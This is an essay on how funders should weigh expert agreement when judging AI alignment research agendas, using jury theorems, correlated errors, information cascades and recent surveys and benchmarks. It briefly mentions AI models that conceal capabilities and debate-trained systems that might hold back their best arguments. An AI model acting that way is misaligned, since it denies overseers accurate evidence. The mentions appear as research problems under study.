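# How much agreement among experts should count when judging AI alignment research agendas

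## What expert agreement could show about an alignment agenda

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. An *alignment agenda* is a programme of research on that problem, together with a claim about why the research would work. There are dozens of agendas, and most entries in a 2025 review of technical AI safety by the consultancy Arb Research include such a claim, labelled "theory of change". Nobody can yet see whether most of these programmes succeed, so funders, AI companies and new researchers rely on expert opinion. If most experts favour an agenda, that is some evidence that it would work, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the experts came to agree.

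Mechanistic interpretability is one of the better-known agendas. Its researchers try to reverse-engineer a trained model by breaking it into interacting parts and describing what each part computes. In Arb Research's summary, they claim that people with a model's "circuit diagram" could predict how it will act in new situations and safely change its goals.

In debate, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question and a human judges, on the theory that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions that would have to hold: the system has become good at the debate game, good play implies mostly honest answers, the honesty lasts through deployment, and the setting can tolerate some errors.

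A third agenda, Scientist AI, comes from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It aims to build a system that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that a certain way of training the predictor keeps goals from arising inside it. Someone could still build the predictor into a larger system that does act.

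### Why opinion stands in for a test

All three claims are about systems more capable than the people who would have to check them. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) contrast this with ordinary work on AI capabilities, where a researcher trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. An alignment researcher cannot put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. The researcher can instead measure proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes of a model's internal workings. Someone then has to judge how far a proxy result carries over to a powerful system that could do serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues count that judgement among the tasks on which people make systematic errors.

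Other sciences have recovered from many bad judgements because later experiments corrected them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led them to abandon it. Physicists wasted some effort on the aether, but an over-optimistic verdict on an alignment method could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

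In 2025, a reviewer asked whether debate would work had to forecast the outcome of unsolved research problems, so much of the answer would be opinion. Experiments had found that debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters have information the judge lacks, but the gain had not carried over to set-ups where that gap was small or absent. No one knew how to guarantee that a system in training would try its best arguments and not hold some back. Buhl and colleagues say their sketch does not yet support a strong argument for safety, though they are hopeful.

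Such forecasts already guide funding. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round of a grant programme that this UK government body runs with outside partners. The round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects won grants, including Scientist AI. The shortlisting criteria are sensible, but none of them tests whether an agenda works.

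### Noise, bias and independence

When a reviewer recommends an agenda that would fail, the error may be *noise* or *shared bias*. Noise is peculiar to one expert or one occasion, such as when a tired reviewer skips the appendix. Averaging over many reviewers removes it because their individual lapses are unrelated. Shared bias is common to several experts, and averaging leaves it in place. If all the reviewers trained in the group that invented a technique, and all overrate it a little, increasing their number from four to forty won't reduce that bias.

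*Shared evidence* consists of facts or arguments that several experts have used. It should count only once, though relying on it is not an error. If five reviewers cite the same experiment, they have supplied one piece of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which ten papers each suggest that a new AI system is not pursuing a hidden objective, and together they look like overwhelming evidence. But if all ten assume the same theory of how AI systems come to behave as they do, and the theory is wrong, they can all fail at once. Papers on agendas can also share authors. Three of the four people who wrote the debate sketch also wrote *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, so the two papers' agreement that debate has unsolved problems does not come from two separate groups.

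Experts are *independent given the truth* if, once the right answer is fixed, one expert's error doesn't change the chance that another is wrong. Suppose two reviewers each have a 35% chance of wrongly recommending an agenda that would fail. If they are independent in this sense, the second's chance is still 35% even when the first has made the mistake.

Keeping reviewers apart does not guarantee that their judgments are independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, imagine a trial in which sunny weather makes every juror see the good in the defendant. Even if the jurors never speak to one another, and even given that the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence that the sun is out, so we should think it more likely that the next juror will acquit too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) adds that sharing a language,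 concepts and methods can also correlate the votes of people who have had no contact.

Independence has to be judged "given the truth" because competent experts agree with one another even when they are fully independent, since they are responding to the same fact. Suppose two reviewers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will both be right 81% of the time and both be wrong 1% of the time, so they will agree 82% of the time. Agreement alone therefore doesn't prove that experts copied each other, or even that they read the same papers. The evidence of dependence is correlation between their errors, which is hard to observe in alignment because few of the right answers are known.

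The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a reviewer recommends 65% of good agendas and 35% of bad ones, each recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. A recommendation with a ratio of 1 would give the funder no information. After a recommendation, the funder converts the prior probability that the agenda is good to odds and multiplies them by the ratio. Even odds of 1 to 1 become 1.86 to 1, or a probability of 65%.

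### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classical argument for trusting a majority comes from the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, in 1785. His theorem covers a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If the voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is correct rises toward certainty as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties). When each voter is right 65% of the time, the majority is correct 72% of the time in a group of three, 85% in a group of eleven, and about 99.9% in a group of 101.

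The theorem assumes that voters are competent and independent. Competence means every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and in the simplest version all are equally likely to be right. Independence, in the form most authors now use, means the votes are independent given the truth.

A modest amount of copying can keep even a large group's majority from being almost certainly right. Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* reports a result about groups in which each member first forms an independent view and then, with some fixed probability, adopts an opinion leader's vote instead. If members are right with probability p, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows only if the probability of copying is below 1 − 1/(2p). For members who are right 65% of the time, that limit is about 23%. Above it, the majority of a large group will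 almost always be wrong when the leader is wrong.

Even when voters don't copy each other, they may share misleading evidence. Their votes can be treated as independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences more than one of them, including the evidence they have all read. When that evidence is misleading, voters who rely on it are more likely to be wrong than right, so the competence assumption fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the theorem that allows for this by requiring only that voters be competent more often than incompetent, in a sense the theorem makes exact. Larger groups are still more likely to reach a correct majority, but that probability cannot exceed the probability that the shared evidence points the right way plus half the probability that it points neither way. If the published results on an agenda mislead one time in five and otherwise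 point the right way, a thousand reviewers who depend on those results will have a correct majority at most 80% of the time.

### A panel of twelve

A funder might ask twelve reviewers whether an alignment agenda would meet a stated test of success. The test must be stated because a vote can be right or wrong only if the question has an answer that does not depend on the vote. "Is this promising?" hardly qualifies, while "Will the trained system give false answers in no more than a set fraction of cases?" comes closer.

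Before hearing from the panel, the funder gives the agenda a 30% chance of passing. Each reviewer recommends a good agenda with probability 0.65 and a bad one with probability 0.35. The reviewers fall into three groups of four, and the members of each group have more in common with one another than with the other reviewers. The first two groups each vote 4–0 for the agenda and the third votes 3–1 against it, so the total is 9–3 in favour.

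Even if all twelve reviewers were independent given the truth, about one panel in ten would have at least two unanimous groups out of three by chance.

Suppose first that the reviewers are independent. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, shows that the likelihood ratio of such a vote is p/(1 − p) raised to the power of the majority minus the minority. Here the margin is 9 − 3 = 6, so the ratio is (0.65/0.35)⁶, or about 41. The same figure comes from multiplying the ratios of the three groups, which independence permits:

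| Votes | For–against | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 4–0 | 11.9 |
| Second group | 4–0 | 11.9 |
| Third group | 1–3 | 0.29 |
| Whole panel | 9–3 | 41 |

The funder's prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying them by 41 gives odds of about 17.6 to 1, so the panel has raised the funder's probability from 30% to about 95%.

Part of that confidence comes from assuming that each reviewer is right 65% of the time. In List's formula only the margin counts, so a 53–47 split among a hundred reviewers would be worth as much as a 9–3 split among twelve. Few funders would accept that, with good reason, because such a close split suggests that the reviewers are barely better than chance. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, use the vote itself to estimate competence instead of fixing it in advance, so the size of the panel matters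 as well as the margin. Small changes in the assumed figure have large effects. If the twelve reviewers were right 55% of the time, the same 9–3 vote would have a likelihood ratio of only 3.3 and would leave the agenda at 59%.

The strength of the evidence also depends on whether reviewers are as good at spotting bad agendas as good ones. Members of a more generous panel might recommend 90% of good agendas and 45% of bad ones. If 30% of agendas are good, they would be right about as often overall as the original twelve. But a 9–3 vote from them would have a likelihood ratio of about 3, because three rejections from such generous reviewers are strong evidence against an agenda.

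The same calculation can be done with the original figures but without assuming any independence. If all nine recommendations trace back to a single review that the other recommenders adopted, and the three rejections had nothing to do with whether the agenda would work, the panel counts as one favourable opinion. The likelihood ratio is then 1.86, and the probability rises from 30% to about 44%. Counting each group as one opinion gives the same result, because two groups in favour and one against leave a net of one in favour.

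If the agenda had a 95% chance of passing its test, the funder would treat it as almost proven, while at 44% it would still be more likely to fail than to pass. The vote is nine to three in both cases. Where a real panel falls between the two depends on how many independent experts it is equivalent to, which can't be determined from the vote count.

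## Check how far the experts agree

In AI safety, "consensus" can mean a joint statement by many experts, a favourable average in a survey, or similar ratings from experts who judged the same items separately. Contributors can accept a joint statement without thinking highly of everything in it, and survey respondents may have rated different items. Separate ratings of the same items come closest to measuring agreement. When ten AI safety researchers rated items this way for a 2026 study, they agreed barely more often than would be expected by chance.

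### Joint statements

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is a joint statement about which technical research would help make AI safe. It came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including researchers from universities, AI companies and government institutes.

An eight-member planning committee, which included Bengio, prepared a draft based mainly on the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired, and about a dozen existing frameworks for setting research priorities. Participants then commented in writing and in person, and the draft went through several rounds of revision. The published account of this process mentions no vote or ratings.

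The hundred or so contributors all reacted to one text, which started from eight people's choice of topics and headings, so they did not supply a hundred separate judgements. The draft also drew on frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, and employees of all three companies took part. An OpenAI researcher's approval of a passage from OpenAI's own framework would add little new evidence.

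A long list of priorities is also easy to accept. The writers tried to include the topics researchers suggested, so a participant whose favourite topic was missing could ask for it. Someone who thinks a topic is overrated can still accept a text that lists it among dozens of others. Because the list is unranked, it does little to help a funder choose between two agendas.

In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a web page from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), the organisers write that their document "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus". That aim gives them a reason to leave out whatever the participants dispute. The document may help rival companies and countries cooperate, but a funder needs to know about the disputes.

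A second conference, in May 2026, produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which welcomes "a high level of expert agreement on research priorities". The document is an update of the 2025 edition. All eight planners from 2025 sat on its 14-member steering committee, and two of its three lead writers had coordinated the writing the year before. The writers did make society's resilience to AI incidents a fourth main area of research, in response to a year of growing misuse. But where the two editions agree, it is largely because one started from the other, so their agreement should not be treated as a second group of experts confirming the first.

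### A survey in which experts chose what to rate

Overviews like the Singapore statement do not rank research directions. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues set out to fill that gap in *Expert Survey* (2025). They listed 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, in 20 categories, and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

Each respondent picked the categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. A high importance rating meant that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. A high tractability rating meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two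 averages to get a "promise" score of up to 25.

The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, or about five for each area. Research on forecasting which new capabilities will emerge as AI models grow had the highest promise score. Its importance score was a perfect 5.00, but only three people had rated it. If one more person had given it a neutral 3, the average would have fallen to 4.50 and the area would have dropped from first place to a tie for fourth.

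Averages from small samples tend to be more extreme, so areas with few ratings often land at the top or bottom of a ranking. Here, the three highest-ranked areas and the three lowest each had only three or four ratings. The area with the most ratings was the detection of hidden capabilities in AI models, meaning abilities that earlier tests had missed or that a model conceals. It ranked sixth based on ratings from sixteen people, and a funder could trust that placement more than the first-place area's.

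Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank, including every area listed under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. We therefore can't infer how experts would have scored those subjects from their absence at the top of the table.

Letting people choose what to rate can also inflate the scores. Suppose the whole field would rate an area's importance at 3.2 on average, while the people who work on it would rate it at 4.3. If only they rate it, the survey average will be 4.3. This can happen even if everyone answers honestly, because researchers who think an area is hopeless mostly work on something else. The recruitment probably strengthened the effect, since O'Brien and colleagues began by inviting researchers whose first-author papers they had chosen as examples of each area.

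They knew about this problem but hoped that if everyone rated their own field, the bias would be similar across areas and wouldn't change the ranking. That works only if researchers in every area are equally generous. An area with a few enthusiasts could still rank above a larger one whose researchers include its critics.

Even a uniform bias would affect claims about the scores themselves. Fifty-two of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or more on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues read this as a sign of broad optimism, but we would also expect it if most researchers think well of their own work. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favoured their own areas. There is some evidence that respondents did not simply praise whatever they had picked, since the three people who rated the theory of deep learning gave its four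 areas average importance scores between 2.00 and 2.67.

### What the averages hide

An appendix to the survey lists the areas on which respondents agreed most and least, measured by the variance of their ratings (roughly the average squared distance from the mean). A variance of 0 means that everyone gave the same rating, and on a five-point scale a variance of about 4 means that half the respondents chose 1 and half chose 5.

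| Research area | Importance (ratings) | Variance | Tractability (ratings) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 0.38 | 4.25 (16) | 0.20 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 0.55 | 4.00 (7) | 0.33 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 2.95 | 3.17 (6) | 2.17 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 (12) | 2.63 | 3.33 (12) | 2.97 |

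Survey respondents disagreed most about the last of these areas, AI designs that could be proven safe. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Bengio and others as an example. Few respondents, if any, mildly approved of this area, even though its average importance rating was 3.92. Only two sets of twelve whole-number ratings fit both that average and the variance. In one, eight people gave a 5 and four gave a 1 or a 2. In the other, nine gave a 4 or a 5 and three gave a 1 or a 2. Neither set includes a neutral rating.

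Feature and circuit analysis is part of mechanistic interpretability. By the same arithmetic, its seven importance ratings must have split four to three or five to two in its favour, again with no ratings in the middle. Respondents agreed much more about testing whether interpretability methods are reliable. A funder who asked only about "interpretability" would have missed this difference. Debate, the other agenda described earlier, came 32nd of the 76 ranked areas, with ten ratings on each question.

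The five areas with the strongest agreement all have high averages, partly because ratings that average 4.67 on a scale that stops at 5 cannot vary much. Low variance also can't show that an area's raters represent the field. If the people who would have given it a 2 chose other categories, the survey would show agreement among those who remained.

### Who is on the panel

Who is asked can even change which side of a question the experts appear to favour. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) asked the public to vote on 15 statements. They ran the polls for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. A panel of 14 researchers had already rated 14 of the statements in private, from −5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement).

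One of the CaML statements was that an extra dollar is better spent on s-risk work than on x-risk work. An s-risk is a risk of astronomical suffering, and an x-risk is an existential risk, such as human extinction. The panel's average answer was +1.2, and the public's was −1.2.

Most of the panel worked on or cared especially about s-risks. One reader, Howie Lempel, counted about five of the 14 who seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, plus two others with a strong focus on suffering. Lempel pointed out that nobody would say this of close to half of all core alignment researchers. CaML had mentioned the panel's leanings in a list of caveats near the end of its results, and agreed that the point belonged at the top. A headline saying that experts favour s-risk work would have been misleading about the field, even though it was accurate about these 14 people.

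The panel was also divided. Its answers to this question had a standard deviation of 3.2, the largest in the set. With 14 people on the panel, the average is uncertain by about 1.7 points either way, even as an estimate of what similar researchers think.

The voters weren't a random sample either. They voted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, although CaML also advertised the polls elsewhere. Still, both the panel and the voters tended to reject the statement that s-risk research is on track, and only three of 73 voters agreed with it. The two groups leaned opposite ways on the value of s-risk work, so their agreement about its progress is better evidence than either group's answer alone.

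Some of the disagreement came from the wording. People who agreed that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering tended to compare the community's attention to it with the size of the moral stakes, while those who disagreed tended to compare that attention with what most people give the subject. Two people could have agreed on the facts and still voted differently.

### Blind ratings of the same proposals

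*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had several researchers judge the same research proposals. Its aim was to build a benchmark for testing how well AI models predict researchers' preferences, which required finding out how much the researchers agreed with one another.

Ten people from a fellowship programme and a research centre, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, judged 135 short proposals for empirical safety projects. An AI model had written the proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four of the ten reviewed the proposals for each question. Working alone, they gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and reported their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their feedback.

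Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. Two people who have just talked may agree because one persuaded the other. A match with someone outside the conversation is better evidence that both researchers are responding to the proposals. If ties are left out, researchers who chose by tossing a coin would match half the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
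|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Researchers agreed 53% of the time before discussion, which is near chance, and 49% of the time afterwards, so discussion alone did not bring the two pairs closer together. The 68% agreement that Baig and colleagues emphasise counts only strongly confident ratings after discussion.

Even that figure is uncertain, because it comes from about 60 comparisons and one researcher supplied more than half of them. That researcher's agreement with others was 59% across all their solo ratings and 62% for their strongly confident ratings after discussion. The rest of the gain came from six people with two to eight comparisons each, and the other three of the ten researchers contributed none.

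There is some evidence that the discussions helped. When Baig and colleagues averaged a confident researcher's original score with the partner's, agreement with the other pair was 57%, compared with 68% after a conversation. The table also shows that before discussion, confidence was a poor guide to whether others would agree. Afterwards, the confident ratings matched other people's more often than before, and the less confident ones matched less often. Talking may have helped the researchers learn which of their opinions deserved confidence.

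The proposals themselves may also have lowered agreement. The same AI model had filtered and polished them before any researcher saw them, which probably removed many of the worst. Almost three-quarters of the overall scores were 2 or 3. Experts would agree more easily if some proposals were plainly bad, so the 53% agreement rate may not hold for other sets of proposals.

### How selection raises agreement to 77%

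The finished benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with its preferred choice 77% of the time. They reached this figure by choosing which pairs to keep:

1. They kept a pair only if one researcher had strong confidence about both proposals after discussion.
2. That researcher's overall scores for the two proposals had to differ by at least two points.
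3. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs.

For proposals answering the same question, the two-point rule raised agreement among strongly confident ratings made after discussion from 68% to 83%, but left only 18 comparisons. The same rule gave 46% agreement among confident ratings made before discussion. The gap between 83% and 46% is the study's best sign that discussion improved the ratings, though both figures come from very few comparisons.

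To get enough pairs, Baig and colleagues also matched up proposals that answered different questions. Often no second researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team drew one score for each from researchers who had not discussed it with the person whose preference was being checked. They counted agreement when the proposal that person preferred had the higher score. Agreement was 77% on the 85 pairs that did not end in a tie. They think this method slightly understates agreement. When they counted only the 50 pairs in which one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

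The cap on repeated proposals made the agreement figure depend partly on which pairs they happened to drop. When they made some of those choices at random instead, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%.

This selection is reasonable for a benchmark, because there is no point in marking an AI model wrong for missing an answer that the researchers themselves can't agree on. But the 77% describes cases in which someone was sure and saw a wide gap. Choosing between two good proposals is harder, and the study's other figures are a better guide for a funder who has to do that. Also, two of the ten researchers supplied most of the 92 preferred choices (38 and 27), and four supplied none.

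### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used an AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, to summarise 129 disagreements and sort them by main cause.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
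| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

These shares are approximate, since the model also devised the categories, but they are useful because each cause needs a different response. Misreading is noise, and a second look can correct it. A researcher who has missed an earlier paper can read it, although everyone who then relies on that paper will be using the same evidence.

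Experts can also disagree because they weigh the same qualities differently. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a proposal because it was a simple first step, while their partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another. They understood each other but kept their rankings. Neither had made a factual mistake, and no experiment could show which of them was right. A funder can remove much of this disagreement by asking experts whether an agenda would pass a stated test, and deciding separately how much passing it would be worth.

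The remaining category, and the largest named one, is different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique will generalise. Such questions have right answers, but the researchers could not look them up. This disagreement matters most to a funder, and Baig and colleagues recommend giving reviewers proposals closer to their own specialities. Reviewers might then judge from better knowledge, but the change would bring back the problem in the O'Brien survey, where the people who knew an area best had usually chosen to work on it.

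### How much agreement to expect

Reviewers who agree only 53% of the time can still be competent. Two independent reviewers who are each right with probability p agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². The reviewers in the twelve-reviewer case are each right 65% of the time, so any two of them agree with probability 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%. Together they can still provide strong evidence, since their 9–3 vote had a likelihood ratio of 41.

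We would expect 53% agreement from independent researchers who each pick the better proposal about 62% of the time, and 68% agreement from researchers who pick it 80% of the time. The 62% and 80% figures are not estimates of how accurate the researchers in the study were, because 53% is close enough to chance that they could have been guessing, and shared bias could have raised agreement without making anyone more accurate.

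The formula is more useful for spotting agreement that is too high. If a funder has good reason to think reviewers are right about 65% of the time, but they agree with one another 80% of the time, their errors are probably related. Easy questions can also raise agreement, so the funder should check whether reviewers who have a lot in common agree more often than those who don't.

The twelve reviewers form 66 possible pairs. In the 9–3 vote, 39 of those pairs agree (59%), close to the expected 54.5%. But 15 of the 18 pairs within the three groups agree (83%), compared with 24 of the 48 pairs between groups (50%). If the question had been easy, agreement between the groups would have been higher too.

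One vote isn't enough evidence, because two groups can each be unanimous by chance. If the same groups kept voting together on other agendas, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the funder would need to find out what the members of each group have in common.

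## Find out what the experts share

Reviewers can hold related opinions because they trained together, read the same papers, heard one another's verdicts or started from the same assumption. A funder can trace many of these links by asking each reviewer where their opinion came from and comparing the answers. Reviewers who have never met need checking too, because similar backgrounds can lead people to the same idea separately.

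### A checklist for tracing dependence

| Question about each reviewer | Sign of a link between two reviewers |
|---|---|
| Who taught them? | The same supervisor, mentor or fellowship |
| Who has employed them? | Overlapping years at one company or research group |
| Who pays for their work? | The same grantmaker, or an employer that gains if the agenda wins support |
| Whom have they written with? | Joint papers, or a co-author in common |
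| What have they read about the agenda? | The same few sources, the same examples, or the same mistake |
| Whose verdict had they heard? | One review written after the other, a changed score, or borrowed phrasing |
| Which assumption does their conclusion need? | Both would change their minds if the same claim turned out to be false |

You can answer the first four questions from CVs, grant announcements and author lists. The other three require an interview or a few extra lines on the review form. It is best to ask them before the reviewers meet, because people who have discussed an agenda may not remember which reasons they had beforehand.

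Shared mistakes are an especially useful sign that experts' judgments are not independent. If two reviewers correctly report that an experiment used 200 questions, each could have read the paper. If both say 2,000, one probably got the number from the other, or both relied on the same faulty summary.

The question about assumptions matters because different reasons can depend on the same claim. One reviewer may favour debate because of its experimental results and another because of its theory, but both may be assuming that people can judge arguments about work they could not do themselves. Asking each reviewer "What would have to be false for you to change your recommendation?" can reveal a shared assumption.

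In the twelve-reviewer case, the funder would check whether reviewers in the same group share many more links than reviewers in different groups. If they do, those links are a likely explanation for why the reviewers vote together. Counting links alone can mislead, though, because two reviewers may share a university, an employer and a grantmaker and still have studied the agenda separately, while two strangers may both have relied on one blog post.

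### Why experts' opinions correlate

The psychologists Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled how two experts come to give similar numerical opinions. Each expert sees several *cues*, which are pieces of information that bear on the answer. The expert gives each cue a weight, adds up the weighted cues, and makes some random error. The correlation between two experts then depends on five things:

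- how strongly the cues correlate with one another
- how many cues there are
- how unevenly each expert weights them
- how similar the two experts' weights are
- how much random error each expert makes

The correlation between cues usually has the largest effect. Suppose two reviewers score an agenda on four cues: its experimental results, its theoretical argument, the team's record, and the success of a similar agenda. These cues are probably correlated, since a strong team tends to produce both better experiments and better theory.

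If every pair of cues has the same correlation r, and random error adds one-ninth to the variance of each reviewer's score, the model gives

correlation between reviewers = 0.9 × [r + (1 − r)A] / [r + (1 − r)B].

A is the sum of the products of the two reviewers' weights, and B is the sum of one reviewer's squared weights, which is the same for both reviewers in these examples. The result measures how closely their scores would move together across many such agendas.

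| How the two reviewers weight the four cues | Unrelated cues (r = 0) | Related cues (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both use 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One uses 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and the other the reverse | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Each uses two cues equally, with none in common | 0.00 | 0.60 |

When the cues are related, choosing a reviewer with the opposite priorities lowers the correlation only from 0.90 to 0.83. Reviewers who look at entirely different cues still have a correlation of 0.60. A funder who wants opinions that are less correlated therefore needs reviewers with different evidence, and should check whether that evidence comes from the same team or experiment.

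Broomell and Budescu also calculated the correlation between experts' judgments that remains once the true value is fixed. In the cases they plotted, it was never negative and was usually well above zero, so the experts' accuracy did not explain all of their agreement.

Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 fantasy-baseball enthusiasts, who estimated the worth of real players from four or five statistics without seeing the players' names. In one group, the four statistics had an average correlation of 0.49 with one another, and the participants' estimates had an average correlation of 0.77. In another, the figures were 0.74 and 0.88. The model correctly predicted the order of the four groups' average correlations between estimates, and each prediction was within 0.08 of the actual figure. This was a fairly easy test, because Broomell and Budescu had estimated the participants' weights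 and random errors from the same judgements they used to test the model.

The model also leaves out shared bias that shifts every score by the same amount. If two reviewers each add a point to every agenda's score, both become too generous, but the correlation between their scores stays the same. A funder has to compare their scores with results to find this error.

### When reviewers see earlier verdicts

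In an *information cascade*, people who decide one after another start to follow earlier decisions regardless of their own information. This can happen even when everyone reasons well.

Suppose five reviewers in turn judge an agenda that is as likely to pass its test as to fail. Each reads the proposal and forms a private opinion that has a 65% chance of being right. These opinions are independent given the truth, but each reviewer also sees the earlier verdicts, without the reasons for them. Reviewers recommend the agenda if they think it will probably pass, and follow their private opinion if they think the chances are even.

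| Reviewer | Own reading | Chance of passing, counting earlier verdicts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For | 65% | For |
| 2 | For | 78% | For |
| 3 | Against | 65% | For |
| 4 | Against | 65% | For |
| 5 | Against | 65% | For |

The third reviewer reads the agenda unfavourably but sees two favourable verdicts. One cancels the unfavourable reading and the other still favours the agenda, so the third reviewer votes in favour. The fourth reviewer realises that the third would have voted in favour with either reading, so the third verdict adds no information. The fourth reviewer is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every later reviewer.

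The vote is 5–0, although three of the five private readings were unfavourable. If the reviewers had pooled their readings, they would have given the agenda a 35% chance. Seven more reviewers would make the vote 12–0, but it would still be only as much evidence as two favourable readings, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. Twelve independent recommendations would have a ratio of about 1,700.

Adding reviewers to the line does not solve the problem. If the agenda would fail, the chance that the reviewers eventually settle on recommending it is 0.35²/(0.35² + 0.65²), or about 22%. A majority of 101 independent reviewers would recommend it only about 0.1% of the time.

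Real reviewers don't calculate so exactly. Some give their own reading more weight than it would get in that calculation, which helps to prevent cascades. Others treat every earlier verdict as an independent opinion, which makes them more likely to follow the majority. Written reasons also help to prevent cascades. If the third reviewer writes "I found the experiments weak, but I defer to my colleagues", the fourth learns of the unfavourable reading. A funder who finds that reviewers saw earlier verdicts should ask for any notes they made before seeing them.

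### What alignment researchers have in common

AI safety is a small field. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* estimates that it had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, 600 of them doing technical work. A panel of twelve specialists could easily include former colleagues, or a mentor and a student.

EA Crux Project also estimates that philanthropists gave the field $110–130 million in 2024. That total does not show how many donors decided where the money went, so a funder still has to ask about each reviewer's grants. One programme can give many projects the same funder, as the first round of the AI Security Institute's alignment grants did for 60 projects.

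Training programmes can pass on ways of thinking as well as facts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), described teaching about a dozen people in MATS, a programme for new alignment researchers. The participants spent two days learning to predict Wentworth's objections to a plan, an exercise called "train a shoulder John". On a third day they did the same for Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest and most influential writers.

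In a reply to the post, Jan Kulveit suspected that too many people had learned to imitate Yudkowsky, and that this had harmed alignment research on average. Wentworth answered that the exercise was meant to keep a mentor's opinions separate from the student's. When Wentworth disagreed with participants, some replied that their "John model" had predicted his objection, which suggests they could anticipate his view without adopting it.

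Shared training doesn't always lead to shared judgements. The researchers in the *TASTE* study came from just one fellowship programme and one research centre, yet they agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. When two reviewers share a mentor, a funder should check whether their reviews are actually similar.

Workplaces may matter in the same way. Wentworth guessed that researchers are slower to question their first ideas at organisations built around one agenda, and gave Redwood Research and OpenAI as examples. Conjecture and DeepMind seemed to him to have a wider range of views. These were personal impressions from 2022, and any of the four may have changed since. A funder can check more directly by asking whether any of a reviewer's colleagues think the agenda will fail.

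*Culture and community*

*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) argues that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The groups include people interested in existential risk and in effective altruism, a movement about doing the most good. The paper examines four activities that hold the community together: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

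They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, follows online forums and takes a job building language models. The student then spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Two reviewers with this history might never have worked together, but they could have had almost the same reading lists and received almost the same career advice.

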